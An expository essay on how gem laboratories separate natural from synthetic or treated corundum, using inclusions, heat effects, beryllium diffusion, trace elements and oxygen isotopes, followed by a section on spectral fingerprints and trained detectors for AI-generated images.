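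*Multi-Elemental Diffused and Melt-Grown Synthetic Sapphire* (Sun, Muyal and Ahline, 2017) describes a 4.21-carat blue stone with natural-looking clouds, some grouped like fingerprints, and no Plato lines. Blue colour had collected along the facet edges, showing that someone had heated the finished stone with titanium to colour it from outside. That heat could have made Plato lines harder to see, so their absence did not rule out flame fusion. Large round gas bubbles showed that the stone had grown from a melt, and a trace of molybdenum gave some further support for a synthetic origin.

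Chemical analysis also independently supported a synthetic origin for the pink-orange sapphire that Chow and Sit identified by its curved band. The analysis found no gallium, vanadium or iron.

Heating can also make a synthetic stone resemble a heated natural one. The Kashan-type synthetic that Lotus Gemology received as a heated ruby from Mozambique glowed a chalky red under short-wave ultraviolet, as many heated natural rubies do. An untreated Kashan sample glowed red without the chalkiness, which suggests that heating caused it. Lotus Gemology could not tell whether the treater had heated the stone to hide its origin or had believed it was natural.

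### How heat changes natural rubies and sapphires

Most natural rubies and sapphires on the market have been heated. Buyers pay more for fine unheated stones, so laboratories need to check for heating even when nobody doubts that a stone is natural.

High-temperature treatment is fairly easy to detect. Minerals inside a ruby may expand more than the ruby around them, which opens disc-shaped cracks. At roughly 1,200 to 1,350 °C, needles of rutile begin to dissolve, leaving broken lines of dots. The dissolving rutile releases titanium into the crystal, which can produce a chalky glow in short-wave ultraviolet light.

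Gemologists call heating below about 1,200 °C low-temperature treatment. It can improve the colour of some stones, but it leaves the rutile intact and generally does not produce the chalky glow. Other minerals change at lower temperatures. In rubies from Mogok, Myanmar, some calcite crystals change at 600 °C, and mica, zircon and spinel begin to change at about 750 °C. The crystals may turn white or frosty, or shiny cracks may form around them. But similar calcite crystals in the same ruby can react differently at the same temperature, because the result also depends on their size, their distance from the surface and the pressure the ruby exerts on them. A crystal that looks undamaged is therefore only weak evidence that the stone was not heated.

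Infrared spectroscopy, which measures how much infrared light a stone absorbs at each wavelength, has a similar weakness. Heating can produce a characteristic absorption peak at 3232 cm⁻¹ (waves per centimetre), but many heated rubies never develop it, and unheated stones can have peaks that look almost the same. *Dehydration of Diaspore and Goethite during Low-Temperature Heating* (Krzemnicki, Lefèvre, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports peaks at 3229 and 3234 cm⁻¹ in an unheated ruby and an unheated sapphire, which an examiner could easily have mistaken for signs of heating.

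The researchers knew that those two stones were unheated because each contained a mineral that heat would have destroyed. Goethite, an iron oxide, and diaspore, an aluminium oxide, both contain hydrogen and lose water when they get hot. To find the temperatures at which this happens inside gems, Krzemnicki and colleagues heated three rubies, a sapphire and a loose diaspore crystal in steps. After each step they let the sample cool and identified the mineral by Raman spectroscopy, which determines a material's structure from how it scatters laser light. Goethite turned into hematite, another iron oxide, at about 325 °C. Diaspore began turning into corundum at about 525 °C. A tiny diaspore needle changed in much the same temperature range as a cluster more than two millimetres across.

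Commercial treaters usually heat corundum to at least 800 °C, which destroys any goethite or diaspore in the stone. Finding either mineral is therefore strong evidence that a gem has not been through this process, but a stone without them could be heated or unheated. Examiners normally look for signs that treatment leaves behind, whereas here they look for natural minerals that would not have survived it.

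A dishonest treater might try to put goethite into a stone after heating it. Krzemnicki and colleagues tried this by soaking two samples for two hours in water mixed with goethite powder, but detected none in the fine cracks and channels afterwards. A test of two samples with one simple method does not rule out the possibility. Diaspore sealed inside the crystal seems safer evidence than goethite in a crack that reaches the surface, where a treater could try to add it.

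### How beryllium escaped routine tests

Diffusion can add colour to a gem as well as fade striae. In beryllium diffusion, treaters heat corundum to about 1,800 °C with a source of beryllium. The beryllium enters the crystal and adds yellow, orange or brown. This can turn a pink sapphire into a pink-orange one that looks valuable, or remove the bluish tint from a ruby.

Gemologists learned of beryllium diffusion late. *Beryllium Diffusion in Orange Sapphire* (Richard Hughes, 2002) dates the first report to October 2001, when the Australian gemologist Terry Coldham told Hughes about a new process in Chanthaburi, Thailand. The American Gem Trade Association issued an alert on 8 January 2002. By then, according to *Beryllium Diffusion of Ruby and Sapphire* (Emmett, Scarratt, McClure and colleagues, 2003), dealers had been trading the stones for at least six months without disclosing the treatment.

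Routine tests missed the beryllium because it barely affects the properties they measure. The stones had the normal refractive index and density of corundum, and their colours all occur in natural or conventionally heated stones. Laboratories often check for added elements by X-ray fluorescence, in which X-rays make the atoms in a sample emit characteristic X-rays. The instruments that Emmett and colleagues used could detect only sodium and heavier elements, and beryllium is much lighter. The coloured zone also contained only about 10 to 35 beryllium atoms per million.

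The first good evidence came from simply immersing the stones in methylene iodide. Many had a pink centre and a yellow-to-orange rim that followed the facets. Natural colour zones follow the faces of the growing crystal, which are unrelated to the shape a cutter later gives the gem. A rim parallel to the facets must therefore have formed after cutting, by colour entering from outside the stone.

This did not identify what had entered the stones, and people involved in the treatment denied adding anything. Gemologists at two laboratories, one of them the Gem and Jewelry Institute of Thailand, suggested that ordinary heating had changed the iron already in the stones. In late January 2002, GIA had the stones tested by secondary ion mass spectrometry, in which a beam knocks charged atoms out of the surface and an instrument sorts them by mass. The tests found beryllium, with the most in the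 orange rims and less toward the centre.

Two teams then reproduced the treatment. Emmett and a colleague heated sapphires from Madagascar with crushed chrysoberyl, a beryllium mineral that miners often find alongside them, and produced all the colour changes seen in the Thai stones. They also diffused beryllium into very pure synthetic sapphire, which turned orange-brown despite containing almost no iron, showing that iron was not a necessary ingredient. In February 2003 the Chanthaburi Gem and Jewelry Association acknowledged that its members had been adding chrysoberyl to their crucibles. Lotus Gemology's *Gemology in the 21st Century* suggests that, without the laboratory experiments, gemologists might have hesitated even longer to name the treatment.

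The visible rim is an unreliable sign of treatment because recutting can remove parts of it, and enough heating spreads beryllium through the whole stone. Of the treated yellow and orange stones that Emmett and colleagues examined, fewer than 10% had a coloured layer at the surface, and most were the same colour throughout. Inclusions can still help identify treatment in those stones. Zircon crystals usually survive ordinary heating, but in the treated stones they had become white, shapeless masses, often with a gas bubble inside. This damage shows that a stone was exposed to extreme heat, but doesn't prove that beryllium was present. An undamaged zircon makes the treatment unlikely.

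When a stone has no useful inclusions, a laboratory needs mass spectrometry. In 2003 the kind of instrument GIA relied on cost between $750,000 and $2 million. A single analysis could cost several hundred dollars, which was affordable for an expensive ruby but hardly for a parcel of cheap sapphires.

### Treatments that imitate nature

In 1981 Nassau drew a general distinction between treatments that match natural processes, which may leave no evidence, and treatments with no natural counterpart, which he considered easy to identify. He put four kinds of heating in the first group, including those that dissolve silk or change the amount of blue in a sapphire. He put diffusing colour into a stone from outside in the second group.

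The first part of this rule works best at low temperatures. Nassau gave 1,600 °C as the typical temperature for three of the four heating methods. *Gods Graves & Sapphires*, an article on the website of the gem dealer Pala International, reports that John Emmett and the mineralogist George Rossman think probably no sapphire gets hotter than about 1,400 °C in the ground. A furnace can therefore reproduce the chemical changes of natural heating and still do damage that natural heating would not. Nassau listed internal cracks and a chalky glow as possible signs of such damage.

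Flux healing also complicates the rule. It follows the same steps as natural healing in the earth, but the treater uses a different solvent, which can leave lead or tungsten behind. A treatment that copies a natural process can therefore still be detected if its materials differ.

Sapphires from basalt fit Nassau's first group much better. Magma heated them as it carried them toward the surface, so signs of heat inside a stone don't prove that a person heated it. Promwongnan, Atichat and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in the Detection of Ruby and Sapphire Treatment in the Thai Market*, add that these sapphires' high iron content suppresses some of the spectral features that laboratories use to detect heating.

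Beryllium is the main counterexample to the second part. Nassau was thinking of titanium and similar elements, which move so slowly through corundum that their colour stays in a thin skin. Beryllium goes much deeper, so this skin, the most obvious sign of diffusion, can disappear. Laboratories could identify the treatment only once they knew to look for beryllium and had an instrument that could detect it.

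Laboratories still cannot reliably detect some treatments. Irradiation can turn a sapphire yellow or shift its colour slightly, and Promwongnan and colleagues report that laboratories cannot yet detect it directly, although newer spectroscopic methods may change that. For now, laboratories can only expose the stone to light and see whether the colour fades, which does not help when the new colour is stable. The GIA report on the Burmese ruby sold by Heritage Auctions gave "no indications of heating", which describes what the laboratory found and does not rule out earlier heating.

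## Chemical and isotopic evidence that survives treatment

Treatment can change a ruby's colour, heal its cracks and fade its growth lines, but nearly all the stone's atoms remain in it. Those atoms came from the surrounding rock and fluids if the ruby is natural, or from the manufacturer's starting material if it is synthetic, so chemical analysis can expose a synthetic ruby that looks natural. According to Rapaport, the 50 rubies in the GGTL necklace lacked the gallium and vanadium typical of natural ruby, and the laboratory warned that a gemologist using only a microscope could easily misidentify such stones.

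Curved striae also run through the whole crystal, but heat can fade them without removing any of the colouring elements, so evidence can be lost even when it extends throughout the stone. A shortage of gallium is harder to correct, because a treater would have to get gallium into the middle of the stone.

### Why makers start with pure material

Impurities spoil a flame-fusion crystal, so makers use very pure alumina. Natural corundum grows among many other elements and takes some of them in. Palke and Shigley (2024), in *Laboratory Growth of Gem Materials and the Attempt to Replicate Nature*, quote John Koivula as saying, "Nature plays in a dirty kitchen." Flame-fusion rubies typically have no detectable magnesium, iron or gallium, which are easy to detect in natural stones. Flux-grown crystals contain more impurities, but these can include platinum and other metals that are scarce where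 natural gems form.

Muhlmeister, Fritsch and colleagues (1998), in *Separating Natural and Synthetic Rubies on the Basis of Trace-Element Chemistry*, tested how well such differences reveal a ruby's origin. They analysed 121 natural and 162 synthetic rubies by X-ray fluorescence, which does not damage the stone and used equipment many gem laboratories already had. The analysis covered up to about 20 square millimetres of each stone's surface, to a depth of roughly 0.1 millimetres.

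Muhlmeister and colleagues concluded that the presence of molybdenum, lanthanum, tungsten, platinum, lead or bismuth proves that a ruby is synthetic. They also list nickel in their summary, but in their discussion they say that nickel and copper only suggest synthetic origin, because sulfide minerals inside a natural ruby could contain them. The more cautious claim seems right. Lead requires similar caution because a natural ruby may have been filled with lead glass.

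Most of the synthetic rubies had no detectable amount of these metals. Molybdenum appeared in 6 of 21 Chatham rubies, for example, and lanthanum in 12 of 31 Ramaura rubies. The stones that did contain them had no flux inclusions visible at 63 times magnification, so the X-ray test provided evidence that could not be seen under the microscope.

For the other stones, Muhlmeister and colleagues compared titanium, vanadium, iron and gallium. Natural rubies generally had more of all four, and the four measurements together separated nearly all of them from the synthetics. Gallium was especially useful. More than three-quarters of the synthetic rubies had less than about 37 micrograms of gallium per gram of stone (µg/g, or parts per million by weight), compared with fewer than one-seventh of the natural ones. In this collection, a gallium level below this multiplied the odds of synthetic origin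 by more than five, which is useful evidence but far from proof.

The combination matters because each element has exceptions. Douros synthetic rubies had the most gallium of any type in the study, natural or synthetic, but no detectable vanadium. One flame-fusion ruby had enough vanadium, titanium and iron to seem natural, although its curved striae were clearly visible under a microscope. If someone had heated that stone long enough to fade the striae, it might have passed both the chemical and microscopic tests.

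### Surface layers can mislead a chemical test

Adding the missing elements to a finished synthetic would probably leave its own evidence. Muhlmeister and colleagues also analysed 23 stones that treaters had coloured red by diffusing chromium into them. Because the colour was confined to a thin outer layer, that layer needed a lot of chromium. Chromium oxide made up 2.7% to 13.2% of the analysed material, more than in any other stone in the study. Gallium or vanadium added in the same way would probably also collect near the surface, so a laboratory could compare the surface with the interior.

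Analysing one spot can still give the wrong answer if the stone has layers, like the natural gems coated with synthetic ruby. GIA examined stones of this kind and found that the boundary was invisible in some samples, and that the synthetic layer often covered only the table, the large facet on top. GIA analysed the chemistry of one such sample. Its interior matched natural corundum, while its outer layer contained molybdenum and rhodium but no vanadium, iron or gallium.

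### How hydrothermal synthetics weakened the gallium rule

Laboratories have widely used a more sensitive method, laser ablation, since the early 2000s. A laser vaporizes a pit less than a tenth of a millimetre across in the stone, a hot plasma turns the vapour into charged atoms, and a mass spectrometer sorts them by mass. *Accurate Reporting of Key Trace Elements in Ruby and Sapphire* (Stone-Sundberg, Thomas, Sun and colleagues, 2017) gives a detection limit for gallium equivalent to about 0.03 µg/g. The limit in the 1998 study was about 7 µg/g for a 1.27-carat stone, and several times higher for a very small one.

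Sorokina, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *High-spatial-resolution oxygen isotopic analysis to distinguish natural from synthetic corundum*, used laser ablation on synthetic crystals and found up to 63.2 µg/g of gallium in hydrothermal ones. They plotted the results on a chart that geologists use to identify the type of rock a ruby or sapphire came from. The hydrothermal synthetics fell among the natural stones, with the red ones in the area for rubies from marble. They concluded that trace elements alone can lead to misidentification, particularly of hydrothermal stones. Only two of the hydrothermal crystals contained detectable nickel, so nickel could not reliably identify them either.

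Sorokina and colleagues attribute the change to more sensitive instruments, but that probably explains only part of it. The older X-ray method could have detected their highest reading, 63.2 µg/g, in a one-carat stone. That reading came from a blue sapphire, whereas Muhlmeister and colleagues had tested rubies and warned that their results might not apply to other colours. The 21 hydrothermal rubies in their study had at most about 22 µg/g. The newer study therefore covered a different range of products as well as detecting smaller traces.

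Greater sensitivity also makes calibration more important. Laboratories often calibrate laser instruments with glass, which responds to the laser differently from corundum. When Stone-Sundberg and colleagues used glass standards to measure an extremely pure synthetic sapphire, they got a silicon reading of more than 1,100 atoms per million, although the true amount was less than one. For gallium, glass standards gave values that were too low. Sorokina and colleagues used a glass standard, so their hydrothermal crystals may contain even more gallium than they reported.

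### Oxygen isotopes

Oxygen makes up three of every five atoms in corundum, so a treater cannot change it as easily as an element present in traces. Most oxygen atoms have a mass of 16, but about one in 500 has a mass of 18. The ratio varies slightly with the material a crystal grew from and the conditions of growth. Geochemists express it as δ¹⁸O ("delta-O-18"), the difference from a standard based on ocean water, in parts per thousand (‰):

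$$\delta^{18}\mathrm{O} = \left(\frac{R_{\text{sample}}}{R_{\text{standard}}} - 1\right) \times 1000$$

Here $R$ is the ratio of oxygen-18 atoms to oxygen-16 atoms. A crystal at −10‰ has a ratio 1% lower than the standard's.

Laser ablation cannot measure this ratio usefully, partly because oxygen from the air contaminates the measurement. Sorokina and colleagues instead used secondary ion mass spectrometry, the ion-beam method that had revealed beryllium in treated sapphires. They measured about 450 points on 16 synthetic samples, nine treated samples and some additional test stones. The synthetics were eight flame-fusion crystals, one pulled crystal and seven hydrothermal crystals, but the oxygen results cover only six of the hydrothermal ones.

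The table compares their results with earlier measurements that they cite.

| Material | δ¹⁸O in Sorokina and colleagues (‰) | δ¹⁸O in earlier studies (‰) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural ruby and sapphire, excluding Khitostrov | −0.9 to +16.5 (mostly treated stones) | −1.7 to +23 |
| Natural ruby from Khitostrov, Karelia | −26.5 on average | −26.0 to −18.7 |
| Hydrothermal synthetic | −14.5 to −7.8 | −5.8 to −0.7 |
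| Flame-fusion sapphire | −17.5 to −6.7 | −5.4 to −4.7 (blue) |
| Flame-fusion ruby | +28.5 to +30.5 (includes the pulled crystal) | +11.6 to +30.4 |
| Flux-grown synthetic | Not tested | −0.2 to +20.0 |

The low hydrothermal values probably come from the water. Most hydrothermal corundum is made in Novosibirsk, Russia, where rain and snow average about −14‰. Flame-fusion values vary much more. Sorokina and colleagues suggest several reasons, including different sources of alumina and exchange of oxygen with the flame and the air.

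Treatment made almost no difference to δ¹⁸O. Sorokina and colleagues cut four natural stones in half and had a gem manufacturer diffuse beryllium into one half of each at 1,700 °C for 50 hours. The average δ¹⁸O values of the treated and untreated halves differed by less than 0.2‰. One treated half had a yellow rim, about half a millimetre wide, where δ¹⁸O had risen by roughly 0.5‰. Two other stones, which had turned from colourless to blue at 1,700 °C, also showed no significant change.

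A simple calculation shows why a treater would struggle to disguise a synthetic in this way. Suppose that a crystal starts at −10‰ and exchanges a fraction $f$ of its oxygen for oxygen at +20‰. Its new value is approximately

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = (1-f)(-10) + f(20)$$

The crystal would have to replace about 28% of its oxygen to reach −1.7‰, the bottom of the usual natural range. The beryllium treatment had a much smaller effect, and only near the surface. However, all the treated stones were natural, so we can only infer that the oxygen signal also survives treatment in synthetic corundum. The inference is reasonable because the mineral is the same.

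### Overlap, cost and damage

Sorokina and colleagues found a clear separation between hydrothermal and natural corundum in the crystals they tested, but the earlier results in the table overlap. Some hydrothermal stones had values as high as −0.7‰ and some flame-fusion rubies had values as low as +11.6‰, both within the natural range. The earlier researchers analysed powder or whole grains, which inclusions can contaminate, so their figures may be less accurate. But Sorokina and colleagues calibrated their instrument with a synthetic laser ruby at +18.4‰, a value that would also look natural. A value in the natural range is therefore little help in deciding whether a stone is synthetic.

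An unusual value is stronger evidence, provided the examiner considers the exceptions. Ruby from Khitostrov, in the Russian region of Karelia, has extremely low δ¹⁸O, probably because glacial meltwater altered the original rock more than two billion years ago. Its values are lower than those of any synthetic in the study, but the highest published Khitostrov value (−18.65‰) is close to the lowest flame-fusion value (−17.46‰). Another Karelian site gave −17.2‰, which is inside the flame-fusion range. Sorokina and colleagues set that result aside because it came from whole grains, which may have included other minerals.

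The sample was also small, especially for ruby. The high flame-fusion result in the new study came from a single red crystal. Sorokina has patented the use of oxygen isotopes to identify synthetic corundum, which is another reason for an independent laboratory to repeat the work on more stones.

Cost will limit how often laboratories use the test. It needs the same kind of expensive ion-beam instrument as the early beryllium analyses, whereas X-ray fluorescence was already common in gem laboratories in 1998. The newer methods also damage the stone slightly. Laser ablation leaves pits too small to see without magnification, and the ion beam removes material from an area about a hundredth of a millimetre across. Sorokina and colleagues cut and polished their samples and coated them with gold, although a laboratory can mount a finished gem without cutting it. The test may be worthwhile for an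 expensive ruby with ambiguous inclusions, but not for most stones.

### Could a maker imitate natural composition?

Using natural ruby as feedstock is the obvious approach, and one company reportedly tried it. In the 1990s TrueGem, of Las Vegas, sold pulled "recrystallized" rubies that it claimed kept nature's "elemental formula". Muhlmeister and colleagues analysed four of them and found no vanadium and very little iron. The stones' chemistry resembled that of other melt-grown synthetics, but with more chromium. If the feedstock was natural ruby, the process must have removed some of its impurities.

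Adding the elements deliberately works better. Stone-Sundberg and colleagues needed crystals with known impurities to calibrate GIA's instruments, so they had a company grow corundum containing magnesium, titanium, vanadium, chromium, iron and gallium. They aimed for amounts typical of natural stones and largely succeeded. The main exception was iron, which they could not practically bring to medium or high levels by pulling crystals from a melt, so they used natural sapphires from Montana for those standards.

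The difficulty with iron might not stop a forger from imitating a fine Burmese ruby. Rubies from marble, including those from Myanmar, are naturally low in iron and usually high in vanadium, and Stone-Sundberg and colleagues found vanadium easy to add in predictable amounts. A skilled maker could therefore probably match the main trace elements of some valuable natural rubies. Nobody in these studies tried to make a convincing gem that way, and the maker would still have to hide the structural signs of synthetic growth.

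Hydrothermal growers could probably imitate natural δ¹⁸O values by using different water. Sorokina and colleagues acknowledge that different water would change the values, but do not say whether they would then look natural. A rough estimate suggests they would. Replacing water at −14‰ with water close to the ocean standard, at 0‰, would raise the crystals' values by about 14‰ if water supplied nearly all their oxygen. The range measured in the new study would then become roughly −0.5‰ to +6‰, which is entirely within the natural range. Flux growers would not need to change their method, since their crystals' values already overlap with natural ones.

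A third oxygen isotope, oxygen-17, may be harder to imitate. It usually varies in step with oxygen-18, but oxygen gas in the air departs slightly from this pattern. Flame-fusion makers use oxygen extracted from air, and a 2021 study by Pack, cited by Sorokina and colleagues, found the same departure in flame-fusion corundum. It was at least 0.239‰ in the synthetic stones and at most 0.082‰ in natural ones. Pack's method consumed more material than a gem owner would accept, and researchers still need to show that an ion beam can measure such small differences routinely. If it can, the test might also work on flux-grown rubies, because hot flux may exchange oxygen with the air in the furnace.

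## Marks of generation in AI images

A laboratory can still analyse a ruby's atoms when its inclusions look natural, but an image file contains only numbers, and software can change every one of them. Evidence of generation therefore has to come from patterns in the pixel values. Many of these patterns arise because a generator makes a large picture by enlarging a much smaller grid of numbers. The enlargement leaves a faint repetition, much as the freezing cap of a flame-fusion boule leaves curved striae.

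The marks appear even when there is nothing in the picture to get wrong. In *Deep Image Fingerprint*, Sinitsa and Fried trained small neural networks to produce a plain grey square. Increasing the contrast revealed a regular pattern of blocks in the output of a network that only enlarged its input. The output of a network that kept the size fixed but repeatedly combined each pixel with its neighbours had faint lines instead, because pixels at the edge lack some neighbours and the network had to fill in the missing values.

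### Why enlargement leaves copies

A row of pixels is equivalent to a sum of waves, and the Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. Slow waves describe broad areas of light and dark, while fast ones describe fine detail. For $N$ brightness values $x(0), \dots, x(N-1)$, the transform is

$$X(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

The four values 4, 2, 0, 2 have the transform 8, 4, 0, 4. The 8 is the total brightness, and the two 4s together represent one slow wave.

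Suppose a generator has to double the length of this row, which is called upsampling. The usual methods are equivalent to inserting a zero after each value and then applying a filter that fills the gaps. With the zeros inserted, the row is 4, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, and its transform is 8, 4, 0, 4, 8, 4, 0, 4, which is the original spectrum repeated. The second 8 belongs to the fastest wave the row can hold, which alternates from one pixel to the next. It appears because every other pixel is now black.

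Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, proved that this always happens. If $X'$ is the transform of the lengthened row, then

$$X'(k+N) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i (k+N)(2n)/(2N)} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}\,e^{-2\pi i n} = X(k)$$

The factor $e^{-2\pi i n}$ equals 1 for every whole number $n$, so the upper half of the new spectrum repeats the lower half.

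The filter should remove the copy, but practical filters only weaken it. The table gives the strength of four waves in the example. Only $k=0$ and $k=1$ belong to the original picture, so anything at $k=3$ or $k=4$ is left over from the copy.

| How the gaps are filled | Resulting row | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros only | 4, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
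| Copy of the previous value | 4, 4, 2, 2, 0, 0, 2, 2 | 16 | 7.4 | 3.1 | 0 |
| Copy at 90% strength | 4, 3.6, 2, 1.8, 0, 0, 2, 1.8 | 15.2 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two neighbours | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 16 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Perfect filter | 4, 3.4, 2, 0.6, 0, 0.6, 2, 3.4 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging removes more of the wave's copy than repeating pixels does, but it also weakens the real wave, which blurs the picture. Zhang and colleagues point out that a generator can't smooth the traces away, because the blur would then reveal that the image was generated. In many generators the filter's values are learned in training and aren't guaranteed to balance. The 90% row shows how a small imbalance leaves a faint alternation between neighbouring pixels, which becomes a checkerboard in two dimensions.

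Most generators enlarge more than once, which produces more copies. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023) compared models that enlarge their internal grid by a factor of four with one that enlarges it by eight. Their spectra had peaks at multiples of 1/4 and 1/8 cycle per pixel respectively, matching patterns in the images that repeated every four or eight pixels.

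### From GANs to diffusion

Researchers first studied these traces in generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which one network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) tested whether upsampling caused the traces by training three versions of the GAN StyleGAN on pictures of bedrooms, changing only the upsampling filter. A simple linear test on the frequencies correctly classified 98.2% of images when the filter copied the nearest pixel, 86.0% with a smoother filter and 84.2% with the smoothest. A small neural network still separated all three versions' images from real pictures perfectly, so smoother filters made the trace harder to find but did not remove it.

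Diffusion models instead start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion and similar models do this in a latent space, a compressed grid that a decoder then enlarges into pixels. Some autoregressive generators, which predict an image piece by piece, also work on compressed codes and need a decoder, so the change of method did not eliminate upsampling.

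Diffusion models made the marks less uniform. In *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022) found clear spectral peaks in images from Stable Diffusion, but much weaker ones in images from two other diffusion models, DALL·E 2 and ADM. Their 2023 study found artifacts in images from every generator it covered. When the peaks were weak, pixels a fixed distance apart usually varied together in an unnaturally regular way. Generators also had trouble with fine detail along diagonals.

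A regular pattern can also have causes other than AI generation. JPEG compression works on blocks of eight by eight pixels, so a pattern that repeats every eight pixels may come from an ordinary camera file. An image model can also learn to reproduce these compression marks from its training photographs. Corvi and colleagues traced one such pattern in diffusion images to a training set made up entirely of compressed bedroom pictures.

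### How to extract a model fingerprint

The marks in one image are usually too faint to see under its content. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, borrowed a method from camera identification to isolate them. A denoising filter produces a smoothed version of each image, and subtracting this from the original leaves a residual, which contains little of the scene. The method treats the residual of image $i$ as a fixed model fingerprint $F$ plus random leftovers $W_i$, and estimates the fingerprint by averaging:

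$$R_i = F + W_i, \qquad \hat{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i$$

If the leftovers are independent, averaging 512 residuals shrinks them by a factor of about 23, the square root of 512, while the fingerprint stays the same size. To test a new image, an examiner computes its residual and correlates it with the average. A correlation near zero suggests that the image came from another source.

Marra and colleagues tested fingerprints on two GANs, one that turned pictures of oranges into apples and one that generated pictures of kitchens. The AUROC for telling their images apart was 0.990 with one fingerprint and 0.998 with the other. With 20 GANs and two cameras as possible sources, the method identified the correct source 90.3% of the time. Some of the errors were between two sources that shared a generator.

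Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018), in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, trained a neural network to learn the fingerprints instead of computing them by averaging. Frank and colleagues later compared the two methods on images from four GANs and real bedroom pictures. The trained network was right 98.3% of the time, and the averaging method was right 64.3% of the time.

Averaging did poorly on newer models too. Sinitsa and Fried tested it on six text-to-image models, using equal numbers of real and generated images, so guessing would be 50% accurate. Its mean accuracy was 62.6%. Their own method trains a network to produce a pattern that correlates with the residuals of generated images but not with those of real ones. It reached 92.8% with 1,024 training images and 87.5% with 128. But each pattern identifies one known model, so someone has to collect images from that model first.

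Recent commercial generators can have strong fingerprints. Klier and Baier (2026), in *Boon or Bane*, made fingerprints for ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4 from only three images each. They scored matches by peak-to-correlation energy (PCE), which compares the correlation at the best alignment with the correlations at other alignments. Camera examiners usually count a score above 60 as a match. The median score was about 549,000 for ChatGPT images and 61,000 for Firefly images.

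Those scores applied only when the test image had the same dimensions as the images used to make the fingerprint. At other sizes, the median score for each generator was below 35, about the same as for unrelated phone photographs. A generator makes a wide picture by changing the shape of its internal grid, not by cropping a square picture, so its pattern changes too. Klier and Baier did not determine what caused the strong matches, and upsampling may not explain all of them.

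### Trained detectors and unfamiliar generators

An investigator with an image of unknown origin rarely knows which model to test for. A classifier trained on labelled real and generated images seems to avoid this problem, because it might learn marks that many generators share.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a classifier on 720,000 images, half real and half from a GAN, ProGAN. They tested it on 11 image-making models using average precision, a ranking score that is 100% at best and 50% for guessing. When they randomly blurred and compressed the training images, the score averaged 90.8% across the models. On BigGAN, which the classifier had not been trained on, this raised the score from 72.2% to 88.2%, probably because it stopped the classifier from relying on the most fragile details. But all 11 models combined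 upsampling with the same kind of filtering layers, so the test could not show how well the classifier would work on other designs.

In 2022, Corvi and colleagues tested detectors on images from newer generator designs. To simulate social media, they also cropped each image at random, shrank it to 200 by 200 pixels and compressed it. The table gives results for the best of the four detectors they compared, trained on images from either ProGAN or Latent Diffusion, a forerunner of Stable Diffusion. Each cell shows accuracy at a fixed threshold, then AUROC.

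| Source of test images | ProGAN training, original files | ProGAN training, resized and compressed | Latent Diffusion training, resized and compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 99.9%, 1.00 | 99.9%, 1.00 | 52.0%, 0.78 |
| StyleGAN2 | 98.1%, 1.00 | 63.3%, 0.95 | 58.0%, 0.85 |
| Stable Diffusion | 62.1%, 0.93 | 58.1%, 0.94 | 99.7%, 1.00 |
| DALL·E 2 | 51.9%, 0.95 | 50.0%, 0.64 | 50.4%, 0.74 |
| ADM | 51.2%, 0.57 | 50.6%, 0.77 | 52.9%, 0.82 |
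| Average of 12 generators | 75.8%, 0.93 | 61.5%, 0.91 | 66.9%, 0.89 |

Resizing and compression had almost no effect on detection when the detector had been trained on images from the same generator. They made it much worse at detecting StyleGAN2 images, which it had detected almost perfectly in the original files. Training on Latent Diffusion images let the detector reliably identify Stable Diffusion images, which have very similar marks, but made it nearly useless on ProGAN images.

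The results for original files are probably too favourable because the real photographs were JPEGs and the generated images were uncompressed. A detector could tell them apart partly by recognizing compression.

Where the AUROC is high but accuracy is near 50%, the threshold is in the wrong place. Corvi and colleagues averaged the scores of the two trained detectors and recalibrated the result with two real and two generated images per model, which raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 87.8%. Accuracy on DALL·E 2 images reached only 66.9%, because their marks were too different from those in the training images. Recalibration also requires knowing which generator to calibrate for, and an investigator with an anonymous picture doesn't know that.

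These figures are four years old and do not measure current detectors or generators. The difficulty remains, however, because training a detector on known marks does not ensure that it will detect new ones. Gem laboratories had similar trouble with beryllium, which their routine tests could not detect.

Some later detectors are designed to depend less on any one generator. *Retrosynthesis of Synthetic Media for Explainable AI Provenance Forensics* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 method by Ojha and others that uses features from a model not trained to detect fakes. Large vision models learn such features from other tasks, such as matching pictures with captions, and a simple classifier can then use them to separate real images from fake ones. These general features are meant to respond to a wider range of oddities than features learned from ProGAN alone.

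*Attribution as Retrieval* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspect picture with a library of one, five or ten images from each generator and looks for the closest match. Adding a new generator therefore takes only a few images. The comparison uses only the three lowest of the eight binary digits in each colour value. If all three are zero, the value becomes 0; otherwise it becomes 255. This removes most of the scene and leaves something like noise. The lowest digits are easy to disturb, so this evidence is probably strongest in files that nobody has recompressed.

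### Testing whether a model can rebuild the image

Instead of looking for a pattern, an examiner can give a suspect image to a generator and see how well it reproduces it. Mahara and Rishe (2025), in *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images*, describe an early version for diffusion models, called DIRE. It adds noise to the image, has a diffusion model remove the noise, and measures the difference between the original $x_0$ and the reconstruction $x_0'$:

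$$\text{DIRE}(x_0) = \lVert x_0 - x_0' \rVert_1$$

Diffusion models usually reproduce generated images more accurately than real photographs. A classifier then learns to tell the two kinds of difference apart.

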